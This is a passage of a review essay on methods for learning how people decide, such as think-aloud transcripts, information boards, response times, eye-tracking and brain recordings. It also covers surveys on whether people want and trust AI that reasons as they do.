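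Morris and colleagues' method can check people's reports only against their choices, so it cannot distinguish between procedures that always lead to the same choices. Accurate reports could still save an AI a lot of observation. In the first study of homes, people's stated weights contained 79% of the information in the weights that the researchers estimated from 100 choices.

### Recording the search for an answer

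Thinking aloud can provide evidence about the steps themselves, but researchers used to transcribe and classify every recording by hand, so most studies had only a few participants. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) automated this work. They recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Every 20 seconds, software checked whether participants were speaking and reminded them to talk if they were not.

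A speech recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then turned each transcript into a *search graph*, a diagram of the possibilities the player had mentioned. Each point in the graph is the set of numbers still available, and each link is an operation.

Suppose a player has 2, 3, 4 and 6. She says "six plus four is ten", drops that idea, and then says "six times four is 24, and three minus two is one". Her graph has two branches:

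- {2, 3, 4, 6} → {2, 3, 10}, where she stops
- {2, 3, 4, 6} → {2, 3, 24} → {1, 24} → {24}

Her final answer, 6 × 4 × (3 − 2), would reveal nothing about the first branch. The graph can also record working backwards. If she had said "I need an eight, because eight times three is 24", a link would run from 24 back to the set {3, 8}.

A program checked each graph for errors, such as wrong arithmetic or numbers that were not available, and returned faulty ones to the language model up to five times. Two of the researchers tested the results by making their own graphs for 50 transcripts. The language model's graphs matched theirs less closely than theirs matched each other, though the ranges overlapped considerably. Making graphs for all 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours at the researchers' pace. The model took less than two hours and cost $74.

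Talking did not seem to change how people solved the problems. A control group of 60 people who did not have to think aloud solved 53% of their problems, and the talkers solved 49% of the same ones. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 15, so talking may have lowered success slightly. The talkers took 125 seconds on average and the control group 118. The two groups also found the same problems hard. Their success rates across problems had a correlation of 0.79, close to the 0.83 between two random halves of the talkers. This fits Ericsson and Simon's prediction that thinking aloud slows people down without changing their approach. An earlier review of 94 studies also found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

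The graphs showed things that the answers alone could not:

- People rarely worked backwards. Only 9% of the recordings contained a subgoal, such as making an eight first.
- Players tended to follow the same sequences of two or three operations as one another, far more than a simulated player who chose operations at random.
- On problems that could be solved only with division, the success rate was 20%, compared with 59% on the rest. Of the people who failed these problems, 47% never tried division.

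The last finding suggests that many people failed because they didn't think of division, not because they divided incorrectly. If so, an AI tutor would help them more by suggesting division than by teaching arithmetic. But this inference relies on what people didn't say, and some may have considered division silently. People often left their reasoning unspoken, as about a fifth of all recordings contained nothing relevant to the game and had to be discarded.

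Some findings also depended on which language model drew the graphs. With Claude's graphs, people who set one subgoal solved 65% of their problems, compared with 53% for those who set none. With graphs from two other models, which made more errors, this pattern was weaker or not statistically significant. The graphs also cannot represent some parts of people's reasoning, such as the remark "there has to be some multiplication here", which matches no link.

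### Adding speech to the automated search for models

Automated searches for the procedure behind someone's choices can find several programs that fit those choices equally well. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested whether speech helps to distinguish between these programs, using records of 72 people who thought aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles.

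For each person, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote short programs to predict the choices, repeatedly trying to improve on the best program so far. The researchers gave the model only the person's choices in one condition and added what the person had said in the other. The model learned from nine choices, and the researchers scored the programs on 10 others that it had not seen. They ran each search 10 times and kept the program with the best score, which combined prediction errors with a penalty for extra parameters.

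Speech improved the score for 43 of the 72 people, or 59.7%. If speech made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one study in eight. The average improvement is more convincing because the gains tended to be larger than the losses, and it had a probability of about 0.001 of arising by chance. It was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations of the differences between the two conditions.

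Xie and colleagues then grouped the programs by structure and found three main families.

| Family | How the program decides |
|---|---|
| Integrated utility | Transforms and combines the gains, losses and probabilities within each option, then compares the options |
| Explicit comparator | Calculates a value for each option and works directly with the difference |
| Rule-based operator | Applies conditional rules, such as treating losses separately, before combining the information |

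For 50 people (69.4%), the best program with speech belonged to a different group from the best program without it. The most common shift was to integrated utility from the explicit comparator, and it occurred for 57% of the people whose best program without speech was an explicit comparator. Some programs shifted in the opposite direction.

Xie and colleagues' results support the claim that speech changes which program the search finds and helps prediction a little. This is weaker than their conclusion that speech can reveal mechanisms that choices alone cannot. The study reports no control that would rule out a gain from having more text. A long discussion of gains and losses might lead the model to draw on well-known theories of gambling, whoever was speaking. The researchers could have tested this by giving the language model another person's transcripts, or the same person's remarks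 attached to the wrong gambles. If those had helped as much, the benefit would not have come from this person's reasoning.

The change of family also needs a comparison. Two searches that both use only choices might end in different families too, since nine choices are so little evidence about a person. It is unclear how much of the 69.4% is due to speech without an estimate of how often that happens, which the 10 repeated searches could provide. The test choices also guided the search, because the model built on whichever program had predicted them best. This applied to both conditions, so it does not obviously favour either, but a final test on choices the search had not used would be more convincing.

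There is a further difficulty with reading the families as different ways of thinking. Suppose two programs assign the same values, U(A) and U(B), to the gambles. One turns each value into a strength and compares the strengths, and the other works with the difference. With the usual formula for noisy choice, their predictions are identical:

e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

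Switching between these families can therefore improve predictions only if the values change too. Researchers would have to test the programs on something other than choices to find out which one matches the person's steps. They could check whether each program predicts what she says about the next gamble, such as whether she sums up one option before mentioning the other.

### What people said about kidney patients

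The kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues collected both kinds of report that Ericsson and Simon distinguished. The 20 participants imagined helping a hospital committee write its rules. They said which facts about a patient should count, then talked through three choices between two patients. Finally, they rated how well five general strategies, such as going with their gut or adding up weighted features, described what they had done.

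Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise changed the numbers before comparing patients. The interviewers had told everyone that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and several participants counted time on the waiting list only once it reached that range. In difficult cases, eight participants decided by a single important feature, and four gave each patient points. One of the four gave three points to one patient for having more dependants, more years of life to gain and a normal weight, and two points to the other for longer working hours and a longer wait. But the same participant added that dependants and years of life counted for more than the other features.

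Such remarks can help show whether someone who treats one dependant and two dependants alike is expressing a value or taking a shortcut. One participant who did this explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two, which sounds like a value. But the participant also admitted to not knowing how to weigh the two cases against each other, which sounds more like a way to avoid a hard comparison. The explanation therefore narrows the possibilities but doesn't establish which one is correct.

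Participants' comments while choosing were more useful than their general descriptions afterwards. Many said that weighing features came closest to their approach, but could say only which features mattered more, not how much more. Some confused how they had decided with how a hospital should decide. The people in Morris and colleagues' studies did better at stating weights, perhaps because they had just made 100 choices rather than three.

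Asking for reasons also changed some people's minds. Two participants revised their view of whether dependants mattered when the interviewer asked them to justify it. Another first said that a patient's working hours should not count, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Ericsson and Simon would expect this, because explaining draws attention to new considerations. Explaining may well lead to better decisions, but an AI that learns from such an interview learns how a person decides when asked for reasons.

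Thirteen interview participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One of the 17 objected to the way AI reasons, saying "They don't think like me," and feared that an AI would rank patients by different priorities. Others worried about errors, bias or a lack of empathy. One participant welcomed having a computer make the decision because it would spare people the guilt.

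The interviews are good evidence that models of kidney choices should allow for shortcuts, as the models by Cousins and colleagues do. But each person made only three choices, which is far too few to check whether anyone followed the rule they described.

### When words and choices conflict

In their position paper, Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but whose choices strongly favour graduates of elite universities. An AI screening applicants for her has to decide how to handle this conflict.

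The AI should first check that the conflict is real. Suppose the manager chose the elite graduate in 40 of 50 past decisions. Those candidates may also have had more relevant experience, and a model that ignores experience would then wrongly attribute her choices to their degrees. To check, the AI could show her pairs of applicants who differ only in where they studied. Keswani and colleagues suggest a general form of this test, in which a system varies the features that someone has called important and checks whether their choices change as their explanation implies. If the manager still picks the elite graduate most of the time, the AI has three main options.

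The AI could follow her choices, as machine learning systems usually do. Choices are easy to collect, and she cannot make them sound better than they are. But this assumes her choices express what she wants. If she favours elite degrees out of habit and would be dismayed to learn of it, the AI will apply that habit to every applicant, more consistently than she did.

The AI could instead follow what she said, treating her stated principle as the goal and her past choices as mistakes. That may be wrong if she was saying what a fair-minded manager is expected to say. Her statement is also too vague to act on alone, because she didn't say how much experience she would give up for a more varied team. To find that out, the AI would still need to look at her choices or ask her more questions.

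Keswani and colleagues favour a third approach: showing her the conflict. The system would present the pattern privately, ask why she thinks it exists, and let her decide whether to change the model or her decisions. She could also mark a kind of reasoning she wants the AI to avoid, such as a bias she had not noticed or a shortcut she takes when tired. They acknowledge that there is little evidence so far about how best to do this.

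This option assumes that her judgement after seeing the evidence is a better guide than her earlier statement or her earlier choices. That is often reasonable, but it gives the system considerable influence over her answer. In the choice-blindness experiments, people readily defended choices they had never made. Similarly, if the AI wrongly tells her that she cares about elite degrees, she may invent a reason for it and confirm the error. Showing her the actual decisions, with the applicants' details, would be safer than showing her a summary, because she could then object that she had picked someone for a different reason.

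The AI also has to interpret her response, because she may reject the pattern either because it was a mistake or because it is embarrassing. If she asks the AI to give elite degrees less weight but then overrules it whenever it recommends someone without one, her stated view again conflicts with her choices, and the AI has to ask her once more or decide which of her judgements to trust.

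## Experiments with information search, gaze, timing and brain activity

An AI that screens applicants for the hiring manager has her choices and her explanation of them, but the two conflict. If she reads applications on a screen, the AI could also record what she opens first, how long she looks at it and how quickly she decides. Such records, which psychologists call *process data*, do not depend on how she describes herself, but someone still has to interpret them.

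Process data can separate models that predict the same choices if the models predict different events before the choice. The committee member comparing two kidney patients might total each patient's points or compare the patients one feature at a time. Suppose people who total points open all of one patient's facts before the other's in 60% of decisions, and people who compare features do so in 10%. Seeing that order once makes the odds in favour of totalling six times as high, and seeing it in two independent decisions makes them 36 times as high. These percentages are invented, and real ones have to come from a theory of how each method affects behaviour.

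### Clicks on hidden facts

Researchers usually record a search for information with an *information board*, which hides each fact in a box until the person clicks on it or moves the mouse over it. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* (Ettlin, Bröder and Henninger, 2014) describes the most common version, Mouselab, and two decision rules that it can help to tell apart. Someone using the *weighted additive* rule multiplies each fact by its importance and adds up a total for each option. They usually open nearly every box, one option at a time. Someone using *take-the-best* compares the options one feature at a time, starting with the most important, and stops as soon as one option is ahead. They tend to move back and forth between options and often stop early.

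A common measure of the order is the Payne index, which *The Relationship Between Cognitive Abilities and the Decision-Making Process* defines as

(moves within an option − moves within a feature) / (moves within an option + moves within a feature).

It runs from −1 for a purely feature-by-feature search to +1 for a purely option-by-option search. The table applies it to the committee member, who has four boxes to open.

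| Order of clicks | Moves within a patient | Moves within a feature | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1, dependants 1, years 2, dependants 2 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Years 1, years 2, dependants 1, dependants 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Years 1, years 2, dependants 2, dependants 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |

In the first two rows, the middle move changes both patient and feature, so it counts for neither. The last two rows could come from the same way of thinking, since in the third she just opens the nearer box next.

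Choices alone often separate the two rules poorly. In *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, the additive rule predicted 80% of people's choices and take-the-best predicted 71.4%, but the rules disagreed on only 39% of trials. People opened 4.7 of the 6 facts on average, and the number they opened had no detectable relation to which rule better fitted their choices. The study's explanation is that looking was free and easy, so even people who needed only one fact had no reason to stop after finding it.

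Charging for each click would make the search more revealing, but it might also change the method people use. Other details of the task can affect how people search too. Ettlin and colleagues report that people search more by feature when each feature has its own row, perhaps because they read from left to right. In an experiment by Coupey that they review, 94% of people with scratch paper used an option-by-option strategy, compared with 40% of those who could not take notes. According to *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, earlier Mouselab studies found that people spent a larger share of their time on probabilities when choosing between gambles than when bidding for them. An AI that observed someone in only one version of a task could therefore mistake an effect of the task for a lasting habit of thought.

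Information boards are cheap enough for large online studies. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* (Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,451 Americans who chose between options that differed in bonus payments and real carbon emissions. Democrats spent relatively more time than Republicans on the carbon figures, and their odds of choosing the option that was better for the climate were about twice as high. But the time someone spends on a figure does not show how she uses it. She might look at the emissions for longer because she cares about them, or because she finds them hard to weigh against money.

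### Inferring how people plan

*A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) extended the information board to decisions with several steps. A player moves a spider from the centre of a web along one of six paths, each three steps long. Every location hides a gain or loss of up to $48, and before moving, the player can pay $1 per location to reveal the amounts. The largest amounts tend to be at the ends of the paths. Two players could take the same path after planning differently. A far-sighted player might reveal the ends first and stop on finding $48, while a short-sighted one might reveal only the locations next to the spider.

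The researchers listed possible strategies by reading through people's click sequences and adding a new strategy whenever none of the existing ones fitted. They ended up with 79 strategies of 13 types. Each strategy assigns a probability to every possible next click and to stopping. A program then finds the series of strategies that best explains a person's clicks over the whole experiment. It assumes that people use exactly one strategy per problem and tend to keep the one they used last.

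In a test on 2,500 simulated players who each solved 31 problems, the program identified the correct strategy 80% of the time and the correct type of strategy 92%. These players used only strategies from the list, so the result does not show that the list covers everything people do. With real players, the best-fitting strategy gave each click an average probability of 0.38, compared with 0.10 for random clicking. Some of that advantage is automatic, because the program picked the strategy after seeing the clicks.

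The inferred strategies also changed when they should have, which is more convincing. Short-sighted strategies accounted for 4.7% of problems when the largest amounts were at the ends of the paths, and 53.4% when the largest amounts were next to the spider. In another comparison, people who received feedback on their clicks used the near-optimal strategy on 58% of problems, compared with 31% for people who received no feedback and 24% for people who received feedback only on their moves. A teacher who saw only the players' moves would learn little about why the two kinds of feedback had such different effects. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* uses the same task to teach people how to decide, treating each click as a stand-in for a mental operation.

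That assumption is the weak point of the method. A click shows that a player wanted a fact, but she may also think about locations she never opens. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that paying for information might change how people plan. An earlier comparison with eye-tracking found that people using Mouselab looked up less information, and to some extent in a different order. Jain and colleagues argue that this matters little when comparing groups who all do the same task. They also suggest that clicking may resemble everyday planning better than looking at a fully visible map does, because imagining the future takes effort too. Neither point helps someone who wants an AI to plan as they do when information is free.

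### How long a choice takes

Timing a decision adds no effort for the person who makes it. The usual theory of what the time means is the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. In the version that Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use, the evidence after t seconds is

E(t) = r × t + random noise.

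Here r is the *drift*, the difference in value between the two options. The person picks the first option if E reaches +a and the second if it reaches −a. The threshold a represents caution. The model implies that

chance of picking the first option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

average time = a × tanh(ar) / r,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Boltzmann-rational one for two options, so the model keeps the usual account of choices and adds a prediction about time. Counting a choice of the first option as +1 and of the second as −1, the two formulas combine into

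r = a × (average choice) / (average time).

Suppose a woman compares two pairs of films ten times each and always picks the first film of the pair. Her choices are identical, so they cannot show which preference is stronger. Not counting the time to read the titles, she takes 0.25 seconds on average for the first pair and 0.5 seconds for the second. If the threshold a is 1 for both pairs, these times imply a preference strength of 1/0.25 = 4 for the first pair and 1/0.5 = 2 for the second. But if she was twice as cautious about the second pair, its threshold is 2 and its strength is 2/0.5 = 4, so slower answers can come from either a weaker preference or more caution.

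Response times are most useful when preferences are strong, because the choices then hardly vary. Sawarni and colleagues derived formulas for how precise each method becomes with a lot of data. The table applies them to a single pair of options with a known threshold of 1.

| Strength of preference | Chance of picking the preferred option | Data needed without times, relative to data needed with them |
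|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1.8 times as much |
| 2 | 98% | 6.8 times as much |
| 4 | 99.97% | 186 times as much |

These savings depend on people behaving as the model predicts. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images, where it estimated preferences more accurately than was possible from choices alone. But the "true" preferences came from an existing model, and a drift-diffusion process generated both the choices and the response times, so the experiment shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

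Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, used response times to recover a group's average preference, which collecting more choices cannot do. Developers usually pool ratings from many anonymous people, whose preferences differ in strength as well as direction. Suppose 70 of 100 raters slightly prefer answer A, with a strength of 0.5, and 30 strongly prefer answer B, with a strength of 2. The average preference favours B by 0.25. Yet with a threshold of 1, about 52% of their choices would be for A, and a system trained on the choices would rank A first. The raters with a strong preference would take about half as long as the others, so their response times would show the difference in strength. Echenique and colleagues proved that choices and times together are enough to recover the average, even if each rater makes only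 one choice.

The test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 of the choices, the estimate that used response times pointed in nearly the same direction as the average of the participants' individual preferences, with a similarity of 0.998 out of 1. The estimate that used only choices levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is small, and the individual preferences were themselves estimated by a model of each person's choices, so the test did not compare the results with what people really wanted.

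The proof also assumes that all raters share one threshold. If their thresholds differed, a person who does everything quickly would seem to have strong preferences and would get more influence over the average. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly shows that a system cannot always adapt to new people from their choices alone, but can if it also uses their response times and they decide by drift-diffusion with a fixed threshold.

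Response times are easy to record. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that even experiments designed for other purposes usually have time stamps. Response times are harder to interpret when people compare language model answers, because someone comparing two long answers may spend most of a minute reading and only a moment deciding. Response times also don't always improve predictions. In the kidney studies by Cousins and colleagues, the drift-diffusion model used response times but predicted choices no better than the two-stage model, which did not use them.

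### Where people look

Eye-tracking records what a person looks at without requiring her to click. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) describes a way to add eye-tracking data to a reward model, the system that learns to predict which of two language-model answers a person will prefer. The method uses several measurements for each word. For example, suppose a reader looks at the word "never" for 200 milliseconds, goes back to an earlier word for 150, returns to "never" for 100 and then reads on. Her first look at "never" lasts 200 milliseconds, and her total time on the word is 300.

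| Measurement | Value for "never" |
|---|---|
| First fixation (the first look) | 200 ms |
| Total reading time | 300 ms |
| Number of fixations | 2 |
| Go-past time (everything before she moves on to the right) | 450 ms |

The gap between the last figure and the total reading time shows that something made her go back to check the earlier text, which a preference label could not show. The method also uses the proportion of readers who looked at each word. This group measure may help predict what people in general prefer, but it cannot show what a particular rater noticed.

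Gaze records could show whether the evaluator who missed a security flaw in some code ever looked at the faulty line. But she may have looked at the line without understanding it, so gaze records are better evidence that she didn't notice something than that she did.

*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) uses eye-tracking to study how people compare pairs of AI-generated images. A link between gaze and preference is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show which causes the other. Someone may choose an image because she studied its details, or keep looking at it because she has already decided she likes it.

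Gaze can also understate how much people use information they remember. In an experiment by Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz that Ettlin and colleagues describe, people copied a pattern of blocks and kept looking back at the original just before they needed each detail. When the researchers moved the original further away, people looked back less often and relied more on memory, though they were still using the pattern. A physician who has memorised a patient's file might likewise decide without looking at the most important number.

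Eye-tracking needs a suitable camera and usually some calibration, so it takes more equipment and setup than recording a time stamp. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* notes that it does not make information harder to find, so it probably disturbs the decision less than an information board does. People who know their eyes are being tracked may still read more carefully than usual.

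### What a match with the brain can show

Brain recordings measure activity that accompanies a decision, such as electrical signals at the scalp or changes in blood flow. Researchers who compare these recordings with an AI model often look for similar *representations*. They show a person and the model the same items, then measure how much the brain's response and the model's internal activity each differ between every pair of items. If the pairs that produce very different brain responses also produce very different activity in the model, the two sets of differences correlate. Developers can then choose the model with the highest correlation, or train a model to increase it.

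A high correlation does not mean that the model and the person follow the same procedure. Of the two rules for choosing a kidney patient, one considers whether a patient has any dependants and the other considers how many. A network for either rule could begin by storing each patient's years and dependants, and both networks would then perfectly match a brain region that stores the same two numbers. Yet they would sometimes give the kidney to different patients, because they use those numbers differently. The recording from that region would not show how the person uses them.

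Researchers can also label a brain signal using the same choices that the signal is meant to explain. *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies* scored participants by how much better the additive rule predicted their choices than take-the-best did, and used this score to analyse their electrical brain responses. A signal that rises with the score cannot independently confirm that people were adding anything up, because any other procedure that led to the same choices would give the same score.

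Predictions about timing are a stronger test. If the committee member adds up a score for each patient, a signal tracking the first patient's score should appear before she has seen anything about the second. If she compares features, a signal for the difference in years should come first. The monkey recordings that showed parallel processing early in a trial and serial processing later were informative for this reason. Brain signals are noisy, so researchers usually need many repetitions of similar decisions. The tests also take place in a laboratory, where she may not decide as she would in a committee meeting.

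### Putting the evidence together

Keswani and colleagues propose checking several kinds of evidence against one another, including information boards, eye-tracking and think-aloud speech. Agreement is most persuasive when the methods have different weaknesses. Having to click to reveal information may make a person search less, while eye-tracking may not capture her use of information she remembers. If she appears to compare patients feature by feature under both methods, neither weakness easily explains the result. Agreement between two measures that depend on the same screen layout would be much weaker support.

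All of this evidence is still indirect. Clicks and eye movements show when information reached her, response times show how long she took to use it, and brain signals show activity that accompanied its use. Someone who opens the boxes feature by feature may memorise all four numbers and then add up each patient's total in her head. Even if the evidence established that she reduces "three dependants" to "any dependants", it would not settle whether that step is a mistake.

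## Surveys on whether people want AI that reasons as they do

Recording someone's choices, speech and eye movements to model their reasoning takes a lot of effort, and may not be worthwhile if people only want an AI to reach good decisions. Keswani and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had asked people directly whether they want AI to think as they do, so they ran a small survey for their position paper.

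### Three kinds of AI

They recruited 150 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and excluded eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI:

- *Process-Hidden AI* cannot give an accurate account of how it reached its output.
- *Machine-Reasoning AI* explains itself accurately, but it reasons in a way that people may find "unfamiliar or foreign" and that has little in common with how the participant would decide.
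- *Human-Reasoning AI* also explains itself accurately, and its reasoning mirrors how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem.

The researchers told participants to assume all three were equally accurate. Of the participants, 86.6% said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI to the others.

Participants then chose between the three kinds of AI for 16 tasks, with "no preference" as a fourth answer. A statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five tasks: advice on a moral dilemma, allocating ventilators, allocating kidneys, deciding on parole or bail, and military targeting. With so few participants and a correction for 16 comparisons, a majority had to reach roughly 62% to be significant, so smaller majorities may have chosen Human-Reasoning AI for some of the other tasks. People tended to prefer Machine-Reasoning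 AI for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging card fraud, and Process-Hidden AI for scheduling meetings and predicting the weather.

It makes sense that reasoning matters more to people when a decision depends on values, but the wording probably inflated the preference, because "thoughtful" and "informed" sound more favorable than "foreign". The description of Human-Reasoning AI also refers to a thoughtful person in general, so someone could choose it because they expect it to reason better than they do. This part of the survey therefore doesn't test whether people want an AI to reason as they do.

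The 86.6% is even weaker evidence, because participants needed to imagine only one situation and could say yes just because they disliked Process-Hidden AI. In many of the comments, participants asked for an explanation of any kind. One wrote, "I would prefer to know the process it used to come to the conclusion". Machine-Reasoning AI would also provide this. Other participants gave reasons that favour human-like reasoning. One often had to present results to corporate stakeholders and had found that they distrust unfamiliar reasoning even when the results are similar.

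### Kidneys and cars

Keswani and colleagues asked more detailed questions about two life-or-death decisions. Participants imagined buying a self-driving car that might have to choose whom to protect in an unavoidable accident, and running a hospital that uses AI to allocate kidneys when it is short of staff. Most considered accuracy essential. More than 25% also considered it essential that the AI decide in a similar way to how they would with enough time and information, and about another 25% considered this very desirable. Deciding "in a similar way" could mean making similar choices or following similar steps.

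The researchers separated the two meanings by asking participants to rank six systems and telling them that all six would match their own considered decisions equally well. Participants' first choice was a Human-Reasoning AI that was easy to understand and that users could modify. Their second choice was the same AI without the option to modify it, ahead of a Machine-Reasoning AI that was just as easy to understand and that users could modify. So participants cared about the reasoning itself, apparently more than about being able to change it.

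This is the survey's best evidence, but its wording has a problem too. The Human-Reasoning AI followed the process that participants "would want" to use, and the Machine-Reasoning AI followed a very different one. Someone who thought a machine's method was better might well want to use it, and would then have no clear way to express that opinion in the ranking.

Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in an AI, once for low-stakes decisions and once for high-stakes ones. The rating for deciding as the participant would was 0.37 points higher when the stakes were high, the smallest rise of the five. Ratings rose by 0.80 points for clear explanations and 0.76 for correcting the user's own biases.

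### Trust in an AI that makes similar choices

Surveys about imaginary systems do not show what people do when they see an AI's decisions. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a US military research programme on battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first and experts often disagree. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to hand such decisions to an algorithm.

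In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a study for this programme, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. They first measured tendencies such as how much each person favoured patients from their own unit or protected their own safety. Each participant then saw decisions by an AI set to resemble them, an AI set to differ from them and an unadjusted AI, and rated their trust in each.

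Trust rose with similarity, but the correlations were only 0.22 when the AI matched people on one tendency and 0.23 when it matched them on several, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to delegate to either the similar AI or the unadjusted one, they chose the similar one 85% of the time. The two results are compatible because a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice.

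*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pilot study of 263 civilians with no medical training. Participants made a triage decision, then saw an artificial decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Some participants saw its explanation, some could reveal it with a button, and some got no explanation. Among those with the button, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker had made the same choice. But the trust rating included statements about whether the decision-maker decided as the participant would, so part of this link came from how trust was measured.

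Smith and colleagues' statistics do not support their conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI. Compared with having the button, having no explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 when the person and the AI chose differently and by 0.64 × 1.41 = 0.90 when they chose the same. Explanations seemed to matter less when people agreed with the AI, but neither the effect of explanations nor the difference between the two cases was statistically significant.

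Both studies measured similarity from choices, so an AI could score as very similar to a medic who treats their own unit first, even if it didn't share the medic's reason.

### Trust in an AI that gives similar reasons

A study of skin cancer diagnosis came closer to measuring reasoning. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built an AI that looks for features dermatologists use, such as grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It lists these features and outlines them on the image. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well.

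| Phase | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 66.2% |
| AI diagnosis | 72.3% |
| AI diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% |

The explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, but the small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. A later eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations produced a significant accuracy gain of 2.8 percentage points.

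Chanda and colleagues also compared the features the AI listed with those each clinician had chosen when working alone. Their measure is

overlap = 2 × (features on both lists) / (length of one list + length of the other).

If a clinician names two features and the AI outputs three, with one in common, the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4. The overlap averaged 0.27 between the AI and a clinician and 0.28 between two clinicians, so the AI's reasons were about as similar to a clinician's as another clinician's were.

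Yet in the 871 cases where the clinician and the AI reached the same diagnosis, this overlap was barely correlated with trust (0.087). Agreement on the diagnosis mattered far more, with trust scores averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they didn't. The increase in trust may therefore have come mainly from getting an explanation in familiar medical terms. Some of it could also reflect growing familiarity with the system, because the phase with explanations came last.

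### Seeming similar and being similar

An AI can seem to reason as its user does without doing so. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi showed this in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), using decision aids that did no reasoning. In experiments with 901 people, participants guessed strangers' ages, whether defendants would reoffend and whether people on a speed date wanted to meet again. The researchers made each aid by changing a fixed number of the correct answers to wrong ones. Some aids had errors on questions that most people get wrong, and others on questions that most people get right. Participants considered the aids with human-like errors more accurate, useful and predictable, although those aids were no more accurate than the others.

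This also casts doubt on the assumption of equal accuracy in Keswani and colleagues' survey, because participants may have accepted it in principle and still felt that the human-like system was less likely to be wrong.

People often describe their own method of deciding incorrectly, as the experiments with homes and films found. An AI that faithfully copied someone's shortcuts might therefore seem more foreign to her than one that copied her mistaken description. Keswani and colleagues cite *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) as evidence that triage experts and members of the public trust AI more when they *perceive* it as deciding the way they would. A developer who wanted only to increase trust could try to change that perception without changing the AI's reasoning. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa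 and Baba (2026) warn that explanations tailored to a user's criteria can steer her decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible.

For this reason, a preference for human-like reasoning is weak evidence about whether such an AI is safe. The participants never used the systems, and the researchers told them that the explanations were truthful, which developers cannot yet guarantee for most real systems. Two systems with the same average accuracy can also differ in how dangerous they are. Each might make 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, but one might cause only short delays while the other sometimes causes a death.

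The dermatology study gives no sign that familiar reasoning makes an AI safer by helping people notice when it is wrong. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI may often need to estimate how much people overtrust it and counteract this.

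A survey can show what people would be willing to use. This matters indirectly for safety, because a hospital does not benefit from a reliable system that its physicians refuse to consult. How an AI reasons may also matter to people in itself, particularly if the AI acts on their behalf.

### Arguments against copying human reasoning

Some critics think trust in an AI should depend on how well it performs. Keswani and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Korteling and colleagues that takes this view, and agree that accuracy is one of the most important criteria. But they reply that some people will still want an AI that thinks as they do for certain decisions, and that machine learning researchers should be able to provide one.

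Their survey does not show how much accuracy people would give up for this, because it held accuracy constant. A survey about medical AI that varied accuracy, reported in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), found that accuracy outweighed every other attribute. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* partly supports the critics. It finds that delegating a particular kind of decision to an AI can be the best choice even if the AI's values differ significantly from the user's, as long as the AI is more accurate or has better options. Trusting an AI with every kind of decision, however, would require nearly identical values.

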